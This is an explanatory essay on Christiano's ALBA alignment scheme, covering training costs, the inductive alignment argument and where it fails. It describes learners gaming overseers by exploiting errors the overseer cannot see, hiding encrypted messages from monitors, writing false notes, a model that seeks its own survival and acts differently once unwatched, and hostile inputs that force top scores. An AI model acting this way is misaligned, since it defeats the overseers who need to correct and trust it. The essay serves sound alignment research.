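| A₂ | Controller operations | B₁, which is A₁ run for 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps of A₁ |
| A₃ | Tenants' messages | B₂, which is A₂ run for 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps of A₂ |

A score takes the same number of machine steps at the second and third levels. B₂ doesn't run B₁, because A₂ has already learned to do in one step what B₁ scores highly after 1,000. Distillation at every level keeps the number of steps from multiplying. If the company skipped the training of A₂ and tried to get the same depth of thought from A₁ alone, each of the 1,000 steps would itself need 1,000 steps of deliberation. One score would then take a million steps, or a billion with another level.

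The human's work is also limited. The schedule's 5,995 scores, at a minute each, take about 100 hours, all at the first level, and later levels add nothing to that total. The human has never seen a tenant's message and affects A₃ only through the two overseers in between.

### Sequences of actions

Most useful agents take many actions in a row. The housing agent might spend a week on one repair, writing to the tenant, booking the engineer, chasing a spare part and checking that the flat is warm. ALBA treats each action as a separate episode. The input is what the agent can see at that moment, the output is its next action, and the reward is the overseer's score for that action only. As with any approval-directed agent, the score for booking the engineer doesn't depend on whether the flat is warm by Friday, so the overseer has to follow and approve the week's plan one action at a time.

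The overseer may carry information from one action to the next only in external notes, such as "engineer booked for two o'clock, part not yet ordered". One reason is that an overseer that kept its memory of the week in internal state would have to run on every action to keep that state up to date. With ε = 0.001, it would do 1,000 times as much work as an overseer that reads the notes and scores only a random sample of actions.

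Notes in plain language also suit the controller, which was never trained to use a long-lived hidden state. An overseer with a private memory could compare one action with another, or reward the agent now for something it did last week, so episodes would no longer be independent. The agent can still mislead the overseer by writing false notes, but writing a note is an action that the overseer may score.

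### No extra cost in use

Christiano begins his efficiency argument with the trained agent, which acts without consulting anyone. Each decision therefore takes as much computation as it would in an unaligned agent of the same size. The agent's weights already reflect the hours of thought that went into its training scores. If the company keeps training the agent while it works, the occasional scoring counts as training overhead.

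This comparison is fair only if the agent is also as good at serving the user as another agent of its size could be. *ai control on cheap* gives a sufficient condition. Let V(a) be the true value of an action to the user, S(a) the overseer's score, and e any evidence the agent might have. If

E[S(a) | e] = E[V(a) | e]

for every action and all evidence, then the action with the highest expected score is also the action with the highest expected value, and nothing is lost by training on the score. The overseer can be wrong in particular cases as long as the agent has no way to predict how. If B₂ sometimes rates a heater too high and sometimes too low, with no pattern, A₃ can't exploit the mistakes. If B₂ always rates heaters too high and A₃ can learn this, tenants will get a great many heaters.

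Christiano thought the condition was a realistic target because the overseer can spend much longer on an action than the agent did. He called the argument informal and said it had no theory behind it yet. The argument implies that any method for building aligned AI could supply the scores, even one a tenth as efficient as unaligned AI, because the inefficient system would be needed only in training.

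### What training costs

The extra cost of training depends mainly on how often the learner needs the overseer and on what each call costs. In March 2017 Christiano divided it into four factors:

1. The extra training the learner itself needs, compared with an unaligned learner. Learning from a predicted reward may take more episodes, and so may making the agent safe in unfamiliar situations, for instance by training it on inputs chosen to make it fail.
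2. The number of calls to the overseer for each run of the learner.
3. The price of a call, measured in runs of the learner.
4. The number of separate learners.

The first three combine into a formula for a single learner:

overhead = factor 1 + factor 2 × factor 3

Christiano said he would be happy with values like 10% extra training, one call to the overseer for every 10,000 runs of the learner, and a price of 1,000 runs for each call. That gives

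10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 10% + 10% = 20%

These numbers are hopes rather than measurements, and the total is very sensitive to them. With one call for every 100 runs, the second term becomes 1% × 1,000 = 1,000%, and training takes about eleven times as much computation as it would without alignment. Christiano also left open whether amplification would multiply the computation an agent needs by a thousand or by a million. If it were a million, the algorithm could make only one call for every ten million runs to keep the second term at 10%.

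Christiano was optimistic about the number of calls because the overseer has to teach the learner only what the user wants. The learner can pick up the skill to do the job from unscored episodes and from rewards that take little compute. So the number of scores needed should depend on how much complexity the user's preferences add to that of the task. Suppose that 10,000 scores are enough to convey what a good reply to a tenant is. If each score takes as much compute as 1,000 runs of the learner, together they take as much as ten million runs. That adds 10% to training that takes 100 million runs and 1% to training that takes a billion. Christiano wanted the overhead to shrink in this way, as a share of the total, as systems grow. He aimed for no overhead because he thought that apparently minor inefficiencies often make a design completely impractical, but he suspected that society could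 cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or even twice as much.

The fourth factor could spoil all this. A sequence of N learners that each take equally long to train costs N times as much as one. The cost is much lower if the early learners are quick to train, as they may well be, because the throttle keeps them small. If each takes a fifth as long as the next, and the last takes one unit of time, the total is

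1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/(1 − 1/5) = 1.25

so all the earlier learners together add 25%, no matter how many there are. In the run with three learners they add 24%. If the 20% from the other factors applies at every level, the two overheads multiply to 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5, and the whole procedure costs half as much again as training one unaligned agent.

The 25% figure requires training time to grow fivefold from each level to the next, which is in tension with the throttle, since every learner has to stay less capable than its overseer. If safety required smaller steps, so that each learner took 90% as long to train as the next, the sum would approach 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the earlier learners could add up to 900%. Christiano suggested reusing the work by starting each learner from the weights of the one before, or by training a single agent that also helps to oversee itself. But a single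 agent isn't straightforward to throttle in the same way, because the designer no longer has a series of separate learners whose capacities can be raised one step at a time.

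## Why each agent was supposed to stay aligned, and where the argument fails

ALBA's many levels are worthwhile only if alignment is preserved from the human overseer to the last learner. Christiano argued for this by induction, starting with the human as the first aligned agent and then arguing that whenever one level is aligned, the next is too. He based the second step on two lemmas. In mathematics a lemma is a small proven result, but Christiano supported these two only with informal arguments.

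### The induction

An agent is aligned at capacity c if it serves the user as well as an ideally motivated system of capacity c would with the same information. An aligned agent can therefore still get poor results. Suppose A₁ chooses a mediocre query because it is too weak to think of a better one. An equally weak system that cared only about the user would have chosen the same query, so A₁ is aligned at its capacity. A₁ would be misaligned if it could tell that the query was useless and chose it anyway because the reviewer tends to overrate long queries.

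An agent can also be aligned only at a level below its full capacity. If an agent of capacity 200 serves the user only as well as an ideal system of capacity 100 would, its extra ability doesn't benefit the user and may do harm. The induction therefore has to show that each learner is aligned at its full capacity.

The human overseer is the easy case. People who score actions by their own judgement serve their own interests about as well as an ideally motivated system with human abilities could, so B₀ is aligned at human capacity almost by definition. (If the overseer works for somebody else, the overseer also has to be loyal.) The rest depends on the lemmas:

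- Bootstrapping Lemma: if an agent is aligned at capacity c, then amplifying it gives a system that is aligned at some capacity greater than c.
- Oversight Lemma: if an overseer is aligned at some capacity, and its scores train a learner of lower capacity, then the learner is aligned at its own capacity.

With the invented capacities from the throttle example, the Oversight Lemma implies that A₁ is aligned at capacity 80, and the Bootstrapping Lemma then implies that B₁ is aligned at capacity 160. B₁ can then train an A₂ of any capacity below 160, and the argument continues to alternate between the two lemmas up to A_N.

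Capacity can rise as slowly as the designer likes, because neither lemma requires a step of any particular size. Amplification only has to make B₁ more capable than A₁, and the designer can then choose any capacity between theirs for A₂. An A₂ of capacity 84 would leave B₁ almost twice as capable as its learner, while an A₂ of capacity 128 would leave B₁ only 25% more capable. Smaller steps require more levels. A tenfold rise takes 5 levels if each learner is 1.6 times as capable as the one before, and 48 levels if each is 5% more capable. The steps also can't keep shrinking towards zero, or capacity would level off.

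This freedom means Christiano doesn't need an overseer that can judge a vastly superior agent, or an amplification method that turns a weak agent into a brilliant one. But the induction assumes that alignment is exact at every level, or at least that small errors don't grow over successive levels.

### Why more thinking should preserve alignment

Christiano gave two arguments for the Bootstrapping Lemma. The more ambitious one treats the amplified system as the same agent thinking for longer. A₁ chooses every operation in the long computation, and because it is aligned, it chooses as an ideally motivated system of its capacity would. Such a system would use extra time to serve the user better. For example, to judge a reply to a tenant, it would ask how urgent the tenant's message is, because knowing this helps it judge the reply. After 1,000 such choices, the result should match what a more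 capable, well-motivated system would have produced.

This argument relies on good individual steps producing a good whole, so it is vulnerable to Ought's worry that sensible steps can add up to a bad result. A₁ is aligned in situations it can assess at a glance, but nobody has scored the full computation.

The conservative argument avoids most of this. The controller can always pass a question to a copy of A and return the copy's answer, in which case the amplified system performs exactly as well as A. Because A is aligned, it should depart from this plan only when it expects the departure to give the user a better answer. The amplified system should therefore be at least as good as A, and better once A finds a departure that helps.

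But an aligned A can be wrong about which departures help. Suppose A answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time when it answers directly. It could also divide the question into ten steps, each of which it gets right 95% of the time. If all ten have to be right and the errors are independent, dividing the question works about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A controller that always divides such questions makes the system worse than A. A controller that has accurate estimates of these error rates would ask A directly, so the conservative argument depends on A being able to roughly estimate its own reliability.

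"At least as good" is also too weak for the induction. If the amplified system only equals A, the next learner must be weaker than A, and the agents get weaker at each step. The conservative argument gives no reason to expect useful departures to continue at every level. Christiano still counted this as an open problem in January 2017, when his slides listed, among "many problems to solve", the requirement that a human, an agent and extra time together outperform the agent while remaining aligned.

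### The Oversight Lemma in four steps

The Bootstrapping Lemma produces a strong, aligned overseer. The Oversight Lemma has to get that overseer's good intentions into a new learner that starts with none. The argument goes roughly as follows for the overseer B₁ and the learner A₂:

1. B₁ is aligned and more capable than A₂.
2. B₁ is therefore a better judge than A₂ of how good an action is for the user.
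3. From A₂'s point of view, then, the action with the highest expected score is also the best action for the user.
4. Training makes A₂ choose the action with the highest expected score, so A₂ serves the user as well as an ideally motivated system of its capacity would.

Step 4 makes a large assumption, that the training works and leaves the learner with no other aim. But the argument fails earlier, between steps 2 and 3.

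Step 3 is that the learner cannot predict the overseer's errors, a condition Christiano's efficiency argument also relied on. In *ai control on cheap*, he thought it "quite plausible", though not obvious, that a slow overseer with hundreds of queries to assistants as powerful as the agent would meet this condition.

### When a better-informed overseer is enough

In a post called *Adequate oversight*, Christiano used a Bayesian model to find conditions under which step 3 is true. A Bayesian agent starts with probabilities for everything that might be the case and updates them on the evidence it receives. Suppose the learner and the overseer start with the same probabilities. The learner then receives evidence I_A, and the overseer receives I_B, which contains all of I_A and usually something more. The overseer's score for an action a is its honest estimate of the action's value to the user,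 V(a):

S(a) = E[V(a) | I_B]

The learner doesn't know what extra evidence the overseer has, so it can only estimate the score it will get. That estimate is

E[S(a) | I_A] = E[ E[V(a) | I_B] | I_A ] = E[V(a) | I_A]

The last step is a standard result of probability theory, the law of iterated expectations. The learner averages the scores the overseer would give across everything the overseer might have seen, weighting each case by how likely the learner finds it. This average equals the learner's estimate of how good the action is, so trying to get a high score and trying to help the user lead to the same choice.

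Say A₃ is deciding whether to book an engineer for Thursday. The booking is worth 0.9 if the week stays mild and 0.2 if there is a frost, and A₃ thinks the two are equally likely. B₂ has the weather forecast, so it will score the booking at either 0.9 or 0.2, and A₃ expects a score of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If A₃ cared only about the tenant, it would also value the booking at 0.55. The forecast may well make B₂'s score differ from A₃'s estimate, but A₃ can't predict in which direction, so it has nothing to exploit.

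The model requires I_B to contain I_A, which means that B₂ must know everything A₃ knows that bears on the action. An overseer can be far more capable than a learner in every general respect and still lack one fact the learner has. The guarantee then fails for any action whose value depends on that fact.

### How a weaker learner gets ahead of its overseer

A learner in ALBA can acquire such facts in several ways, including through the observation z, which gives the housing company's A₃ the tenants' responses even when nobody scores its reply. Suppose one repair firm always offers same-day appointments, but its engineers turn up only 30% of the time. A₃ may learn this from thousands of responses by annoyed tenants. B₂ consists of A₂, which has trained only on controller operations, so it has never seen those responses and assumes that engineers keep 90% of their appointments.

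If a visit the same day is worth 1.0 to the tenant and a missed appointment is worth 0.1, B₂ gives the booking

0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91

but A₃ has the information to value it at

0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

A reliable firm could come the next morning, and both of them value that option at 0.8. An agent that cared about the tenant would call the reliable firm, but training pushes A₃ towards the other firm because 0.91 is more than 0.8.

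Step 2 can be true here by a wide margin. Let A₃ choose among 1,000 possible replies, and let B₂ score 999 of them exactly right and overrate only the unreliable firm, by 0.54. Its average error is then 0.00054. Suppose A₃'s own estimates are off by 0.1 for each of the 999 and right for the last. Its average error is 0.0999, which is 185 times as large. B₂ is the better judge of a reply picked at random, but the reply it scores highest is the one it gets wrong. If A₃ used its own crude estimates on the tenant's behalf, it would still get a reply worth at least 0.6.

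Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because the learner searches for actions that get high scores, and an action can get a high score either by being good or by having a fault that the overseer misses. The harder the learner searches, the more likely it is to find one with such a fault. If the learner has no information about the fault either, an ideally motivated system of the same capacity would have made the same mistake, so the lemma fails only when the learner has such information. That happens often, because producing an action tends to reveal things about it that the finished action doesn't show.

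### Plagiarism and other faults that are hard to see

Christiano described this difficulty in a March 2016 post as the informed oversight problem. One agent chooses an action, and a more capable agent, the overseer, gives it a reward between 0 and 1. The first agent tries only to maximise the reward. The problem is to design how the overseer acts so that the first agent does its best for the overseer's real goal.

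His main example is plagiarism. Suppose a system has to produce a work of art for an overseer that values originality. The system can copy an obscure work with little effort. The overseer may be a much better critic than the system is an artist, but it can't judge by taste alone whether the same picture already exists. It would have to compare the picture with every work the system might have seen, while the system needs only one source and knows which one it used.

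*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the plagiarism example to a system that writes novels. A simple rewriting scheme could hide the copying from a text search, although anyone who compared the two books would notice it at once. The agenda distinguishes informed oversight from the scalable oversight problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which feedback is scarce because it is expensive. Informed oversight remains difficult even if feedback is free, because the overseer may face a complex and possibly deceptive system.

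They also described a purer case, in which a system is supposed to draw pictures of cats without hiding messages in them. The lowest-order bits of an image, which barely affect how it looks, would normally be random. The system could encrypt a message with a third party's public key and put the result in those bits. Without the matching private key, the encrypted message looks just as random as the bits it replaces. However intelligent the overseer is, it can't tell such a picture from one without a message, so it has to give both the same score.

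Some hidden facts are easier to bring out than others. The reference page *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016, last edited 24 March 2016) gives the example of a Sudoku with many solutions. The learner fills in part of the grid and earns a reward if that part belongs to some complete solution. The overseer can also solve the puzzle, but its solutions probably won't match what the learner wrote. A commenter on Arbital's copy of the page pointed out that the learner could show its full solution and has an incentive to do so. With the cat pictures, there is no short proof that an image is innocent, only a proof that it is guilty, which the learner has an incentive to withhold. The commenter added that real decisions have many arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs a way to elicit the unfavourable ones.

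### One query against 2¹⁶⁰

Christiano also reduced the problem to a mathematical model in which both agents query an oracle, a black box that gives a fixed but random answer to each input. An agent can learn an answer only by querying the oracle, so its capacity is the number of queries it can make. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how large an advantage the overseer would need.

In a small version of the model, the learner receives a 20-bit target x and has to find a 200-bit string y for which the oracle returns x. The user wants the learner to find y for itself. The honest method is to try one string after another. Each has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of giving the right 20 bits, so the search takes about 1,048,576 queries on average. The learner can also cheat by sending x together with any 160-bit key, and the oracle then returns a y that fits. This takes one query and represents copying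 somebody else's novel.

The overseer can check with a single query that y gives x. It can't easily check that y is not a copy, because it would have to try every key the learner might have used, and there are 2¹⁶⁰ of them, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The answers are random, so reasoning can't shorten the list. An overseer with a billion times as many queries as the honest search needs could try only about one key in 10³³. Copies do still differ from honest answers. About 2¹⁸⁰ strings fit the target and at most 2¹⁶⁰ of them are copies, so an honest search almost never finds a copy by accident.

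Since the overseer can't tell honest success from cheating, it has to reward them equally. If that reward is high, the learner cheats, which saves it a million queries. Throttling the learner makes this worse. With a limit of 1,000 queries, it has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding honestly and is certain to succeed by cheating. An ideally motivated system with the same limit would usually return nothing. The learner is therefore not aligned at its capacity, even though its overseer is far more capable and has no bad intentions, so the Oversight Lemma is false within the model.

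A similar example on Arbital uses SHA-256, a standard function whose output is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. The learner is supposed to produce a string that did not come from the function. It could choose the string at random, and one proposal there is to make it do so in a provably random way. That would also work for the cat pictures, but not for a novel, because people don't write novels at random.

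The overseer could also give a low score to anything it can't vouch for. In the oracle model that means a low score for every string, including the honest ones, so the learner has no reason to search. In practice, the policy would also make the agent less competitive. Christiano argued in later discussion that an agent learns many useful regularities from its training data that are hard to explain. If the overseer refuses to reward actions that rest on them, the agent can't use that knowledge for the user, while an unaligned competitor can. The overseer also can't neatly sort actions into those it understands and those it doesn't, since nearly every action has some consequences that nobody foresaw.

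### Reading the computation

If the learner knows something relevant, that knowledge must be somewhere in the record C, which ALBA's overseer receives along with the action. In the oracle model, the record solves the problem completely. It lists the learner's queries, so if one of them contains a key, the overseer can repeat it and see that it produces y, which takes one query instead of 2¹⁶⁰.

Some real systems would be almost as easy to check. If a painting program looks up pictures in an external memory, the overseer can see which pictures it looked at. But a neural network may have memorized a novel during training. When it reproduces the novel, the record shows millions of multiplications and no lookup step, and the weights that encode the novel look like all the others. The overseer has the full record but may not be able to tell from it that the output is a copy.

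ALBA's overseer is poorly suited to doing this. It works on a few short phrases at a time, whereas the record of a network's computation is a huge table of numbers with no agreed meaning. Pointers let the controller reach any part of the table, but it would still need a way to interpret what it found. A related complaint on Arbital is that the remedy requires the overseer to understand the learner's particular architecture, so it doesn't work for learners in general.

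Taylor and colleagues reviewed the methods available in 2016 for making such systems more transparent. One approximates a network's behaviour near a single decision with a simple formula that shows which inputs mattered most. Others measure how much each input influenced the result, or build the whole system from short lists of rules that a person can read. Taylor and colleagues considered this a good first step, but said that none of the work had dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors, and that researchers did not yet know what kind of guarantee to look for. Researchers have since tested overseers that read a model's written reasoning, which was not an option for the networks Christiano had in mind.

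### Paying the learner to explain itself

Christiano next proposed having the learner do the interpreting. It outputs a report along with its action, and its reward is the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for how informative the report is. A program that writes novels, for instance, would output a novel and a list of the books it drew on.

No size of bonus works. Suppose an original novel gets a rating of 0.6, while a copied one gets 0.9 if the agent conceals the copying in its report and 0 if it admits it. The overseer learns a lot from a confession and very little from the report on an original novel.

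| What the learner does | Rating of the novel | Total with a small bonus | Total with a large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an honest novel and reports little | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.02 = 0.62 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Copies and conceals it | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 |
| Copies and confesses | 0 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 |

The learner copies instead of writing an honest novel whether the bonus is small or large. With the small bonus it doesn't disclose the copying, and with the large one it copies in order to get the bonus for disclosing it. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general, because a bonus for information rewards the learner for choosing actions that give it more to disclose.

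It is also unclear what a report should contain. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that could plagiarise, hide messages in innocent material (steganography), and commit some further offence that nobody has thought of. They didn't know what form of report would be open-ended enough to reveal all three.

Christiano then considered separating the two rewards. The learner is still one network, but the part that chooses the action trains only on the overseer's rating, and the part that writes the report trains only on how informative the report is. Each output has its own gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. A confession no longer increases the reward for the action part, so training no longer encourages copying for the sake of confessing it.

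The action part still earns 0.9 for copying if the report misses it, but 0 if the report mentions it. Training therefore favours whatever kinds of copying the report part can't detect, so the two parts of the network work against each other. The report part may have access to every number that the action part computes, but nothing encourages the action part to store information in a form that the report part can use. Because the two parts have separate rewards, training also has no single quantity to improve, and there is no guarantee that it will settle on honest actions with full reports. It may cycle instead, as the action part develops new ways to copy undetected and the report part learns to describe the old ones.

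### Two proposals from William Saunders

Saunders tried to repair these schemes in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, keeping the bonus for explanations but changing when the overseer applies what it learns from them. The overseer rates each action before reading its explanation, using only what it learned from earlier explanations. The bonus goes only to information that is new to the overseer. A learner that has found a way to copy novels does best to use it and explain it, since it collects both a good rating and the bonus. If it copies that way again, the overseer recognises the method and gives a low score. The learner doesn't withhold the explanation to protect its future rewards, because each action is a separate episode.

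This deliberately rewards each bad action once, which is tolerable only if the actions do little harm during training. Saunders also pointed out that explaining is hard to learn, because each kind of explanation earns a reward only once. The learner may be able to carry out a trick before it can explain it, and until then nobody could detect the misalignment. His proposal also fails for tricks that have no general explanation. The oracle model contains such a trick, because a learner that reveals the key it used still leaves the overseer with 2¹⁶⁰ − 1 others to worry about.

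Saunders's other post, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, accepts that the overseer will rarely catch the learner and raises the penalty to make up for it. The overseer needs some test that detects a forbidden action with a probability greater than zero, however small. When the test succeeds, the learner receives a negative reward in inverse proportion to that probability, which makes the expected reward of any action it knows to be forbidden negative. If the test catches one copied novel in a hundred, and a copied novel otherwise earns 0.9, a penalty of 100 brings the average down to

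0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.11

If the overseer had a one in a hundred chance of catching the cheat, an ordinary learning algorithm would soon receive the penalty and learn from it. In the oracle model, an overseer that tries one random key per episode has a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of catching the cheat, so the penalty has to be about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The chance that the overseer ever applies it in a billion episodes is less than one in 10³⁸. An agent that reasons about expected reward from a description of the rules might still be deterred, but a policy-gradient learner would not be, because it changes only in response to rewards it has received, and all of those would have reinforced cheating.

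None of these remedies is enough to show that a more capable overseer will produce an aligned learner. Christiano continued to consider informed oversight necessary for training agents with reinforcement learning, because the reward has to reflect whatever the agent knows about its own action. But in a note he later added to the March 2016 post, he wrote that by the end of 2016 he no longer considered it the most serious problem.

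## Small errors, hostile inputs and the other gaps Christiano listed

ALBA's inductive argument assumes that each agent is aligned on every input. No trained network meets that standard, and most of the other problems Christiano listed in the ALBA post follow from this. A learner may fail badly the first time it encounters something new, and a failure too rare to matter in one agent can become common in an overseer that calls the agent a thousand times.

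### Failures that come before the correction

Suppose the housing company's A₃ has never received a message about carbon monoxide. A tenant writes that the boiler flame has turned yellow and everyone in the flat has a headache, and A₃ books an engineer for Thursday, as it would for any boiler fault. If the overseer happens to evaluate this episode, A₃ gets a score of 0 and learns to do better, but the tenants may be dead by then.

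Learning theory can sometimes guarantee that a learner won't make too many mistakes in total. In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), Christiano described two limits of this guarantee. First, it counts only the mistakes that the learner gets feedback on. If the overseer scores 1% of decisions, the learner makes about 100 bad decisions for each one the overseer scores. With ε = 0.001, as in the example of ALBA's scoring schedule, it makes about 1,000. Second, the guarantee doesn't cover when the mistakes happen, so Christiano wanted designs that would work even if mistakes happened at the worst possible moments.

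He thought designers could achieve this by building composite systems that still work when a few components fail, or by training learners to recognise inputs they don't understand, so that the learners can stop or ask for help.

A system made of many calls doesn't automatically tolerate component failures, as one of Christiano's earlier proposals shows. Suppose someone asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and about 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if it is consistent with the two new ones. The overseer then picks one half at random and repeats the check, until it reaches a single number that a person can check by hand.

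This works if the AI is never wrong. But suppose it makes a single error and treats 1 as prime. The range contains 1,007 primes, so the right answer is "odd", but the AI always answers "even". Its answers are all consistent with one another, and the random path reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 tries. Christiano concluded that such a system needs a way to focus the learner on the cases most likely to surprise it.

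He also gave a reason to take the worst-case timing literally. Training keeps models that score well, and a model might score well because it aims to survive and has worked out that it needs good scores to do so. It could behave differently once its survival no longer depended on its scores. Christiano called this somewhat outlandish and didn't know whether it could happen. Continued feedback would eventually favour an honest model over this one, but that helps only if people can tolerate a few failures in the meantime.

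### Looking for bad inputs in advance

For learners that can detect their own uncertainty, the ALBA post pointed to a scheme now preserved on Arbital as *Synthesizing training data*. An extra network, the distinguisher, is trained to tell training inputs from inputs that arrive in use. If it assigns more than 99% probability to a new input having arrived in use, the system stops and warns the user. The distinguisher has to be as good as the learner at detecting differences between inputs. Otherwise the learner could behave strangely because of a difference the distinguisher missed.

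However, a good distinguisher rejects far too much. If every message carries a date, the distinguisher can easily separate today's messages from yesterday's training data, and the system would refuse them all. Christiano's remedy was another network, the synthesizer, which is rewarded for generating inputs that the distinguisher classifies as real ones from the next day. The learner can then train on such inputs before they arrive. The synthesizer could also be rewarded for realistic inputs that the learner handles badly, such as the message about the yellow flame. Christiano thought the scheme was "not very good" but took it as a sign that the problem had a solution.

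Three months after the ALBA post, Christiano described the search for bad inputs in a formal model in *Learning with catastrophes*, which deals with failures that nobody would accept even once. During training, the learner's designers can ask a judge whether any record of observations and actions is catastrophic, even if the events never happened, but there is no time to ask when the learner is in use. With unlimited computing power, the designers could run the learner in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever they found a catastrophe, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. A competent learner would need only a limited number of these corrections.

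There are too many possible environments to search them all. Even a 100-character message made only of lower-case letters and spaces can take 27¹⁰⁰ forms, about 10¹⁴³. A practical version replaces the full search with an adversary, a network that gets +1 when it provokes a catastrophe and −1 when it doesn't. The real episode begins once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

But an adversary can stop finding failures while the learner still has some. In 2018 Christiano imagined a case where finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 30th would then take 34 years to find, but it may still occur in the outside world, which is far more complex than any training process.

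### How errors grow from level to level

The judge in this model has to be more competent than the learner. ALBA's judge would be the overseer from the level below, which makes errors of its own.

Suppose A₁ errs on one input in a million. B₁ makes 1,000 calls to A₁ in each evaluation, and any bad call can spoil the result. If the errors are independent, B₁ goes wrong with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

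If A₂ inherits this rate from its overseer, it errs once in 1,000, and the figure for B₂ is

1 − (1 − 10⁻³)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

B₂ is therefore wrong more than half the time, even though a test of A₁ on 10,000 random inputs would have had a 99% chance of finding no errors.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that A₂ inherits the full error rate. That assumption fits a learner that imitates its overseer better than one that learns from scores. Christiano pointed out that if an overseer fails at random 1% of the time, the expected reward for an action changes by only about 0.01, so an action worth 0 still looks much worse than one worth 0.9. But this averaging helps only when the overseer usually gets the case right, so if B₁ misjudges a certain kind of question every time, A₂ learns the same mistake.

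For the same reason, the search for bad inputs has to extend beyond the agent the company will use. Suppose the synthesizer produces the carbon monoxide message for A₃. Training on it helps only if B₂ scores the replies correctly. B₂ consists of 1,000 steps of A₂, and the message may lead to questions that A₂ has never seen, such as what a yellow flame means. The search therefore has to cover A₂'s questions too, and B₁ has to judge how A₂ handles them. B₁ in turn depends on A₁, so the search continues down to the level where a human reads the registers. Testing only the top level could miss a fault in a single small step several levels down.

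### Voting among copies

In October 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which turns an agent that usually works into a slower one that fails less often. The idea comes from engineering. If three independent copies each fail with probability ε, a majority fails only when at least two of them do:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

For ε = 0.001, this is about 0.000003. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) give the same figures for engines in *Principles of Computer System Design*, where one engine is 0.999 reliable and three together are 0.999997 reliable.

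Whether this solves the problem for ALBA depends on where the vote happens. The table starts with an error rate of one in a million for A₁ and again assumes that each learner has the same error rate as its overseer.

| Overseer | No vote | Vote on the final score | Vote on every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | 0.1% | 3 in a million | 3 in a billion |
| B₂ | 63% | 27 in a million | 3 in 10¹⁴ |
| B₃ | Nearly 100% | 0.2% | 2 in 10²⁴ |
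| B₄ | Nearly 100% | 96% | Almost zero |

With a vote on the final score, a small error rate ε becomes about 3 × (1,000ε)² at the next level. This is lower than ε only if ε is below one in three million, and A₁'s error rate isn't that low. With a vote on every call, the next rate is about 1,000 × 3ε², which is lower than ε whenever ε is below one in 3,000. Both arrangements triple the number of calls. Christiano's code uses the second, taking a vote on each call before combining them.

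The 96% in the table also shows that voting does harm once components fail more often than they work. In Saltzer and Kaashoek's example, when a single engine has a 0.25 chance of still running, the group of three has a chance of about 0.15.

Agents are harder to combine than engines because a question can have many good answers. Three copies of A₃ might write three different sensible replies to a tenant, and none would have a majority. In Christiano's version, the copies discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and each then marks every proposal it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approval.

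This works only if sound copies can recognise good proposals better than chance. If an agent picks at random from 100 answers, 99 of them good, and sound copies can't agree on which are good, voting can't bring the error rate below 1%. The copies also need similar abilities, because a failed copy that is much cleverer than the other two could support whichever of their proposals has a flaw they haven't noticed.

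Long tasks add another difficulty because each copy may have its own plan. If the group follows the first step of one copy's plan and that copy later fails, the others may not know how to continue. Christiano answered that the copies must agree on shared notes that any of them could act on.

All this discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the question, so voting makes the system a little less capable. Let a round of voting cut errors by a factor R and cost Δ in capability, and let a round of ALBA's ordinary amplification multiply errors by R′ and add Δ′. The combination makes progress without losing reliability if

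Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Suppose amplification adds 10 units of capability but multiplies errors by 1,000, and each vote cuts errors tenfold. Each amplification then needs three votes. If a vote removes 2 units of capability, the system gains 4 overall, but if a vote removes 4, the system loses 2. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that amplification would add more capability than the votes removed. If it didn't, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

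### When the copies fail together

The calculations so far assume that copies fail independently, which is hard to arrange for copies of the same network. Suppose 10% of a learner's errors affect all three copies at once. Voting removes most of the other errors but not these, so errors still grow about a hundredfold per level. Even with a vote on every call, B₁ errs once in 10,000 evaluations, B₂ about once in 100, and B₃ about 71% of the time. Voting delays the collapse by one level. Errors would stop growing only if fewer than one in 1,000 were shared.

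Separately trained networks might share fewer errors, but they could still learn the same mistakes from the same overseer. Software engineers ran into a similar problem when separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Experiments showed that the versions would not necessarily fail independently.

Christiano therefore distinguished chance failures from failures caused by a particular input. In *Universality and security amplification*, a later account of the problem, he imagined a person who feels an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. A group of such people is safer than any one of them, because two are unlikely to have the urge on the same day. But a group of ten copies of a person offers no such protection against a clever argument for sabotage, because all the copies who hear it will be convinced.

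### Hostile inputs

Anyone who can message the housing company can search for such inputs. A phrase in a message might make A₂ return a score of 1 whatever the question. The phrase might have no effect on a person and work only because of an accident of training.

Hostile inputs weaken the conservative argument for the Bootstrapping Lemma, which relies on the controller departing from A's own answer only when this helps. The controller makes that choice after reading part of the input, so a hostile one can corrupt the choice. A long computation also gives an attacker more opportunities, because A might answer the original question safely in one step but fail on one of the 1,000 smaller questions that come up when it breaks the message into parts.

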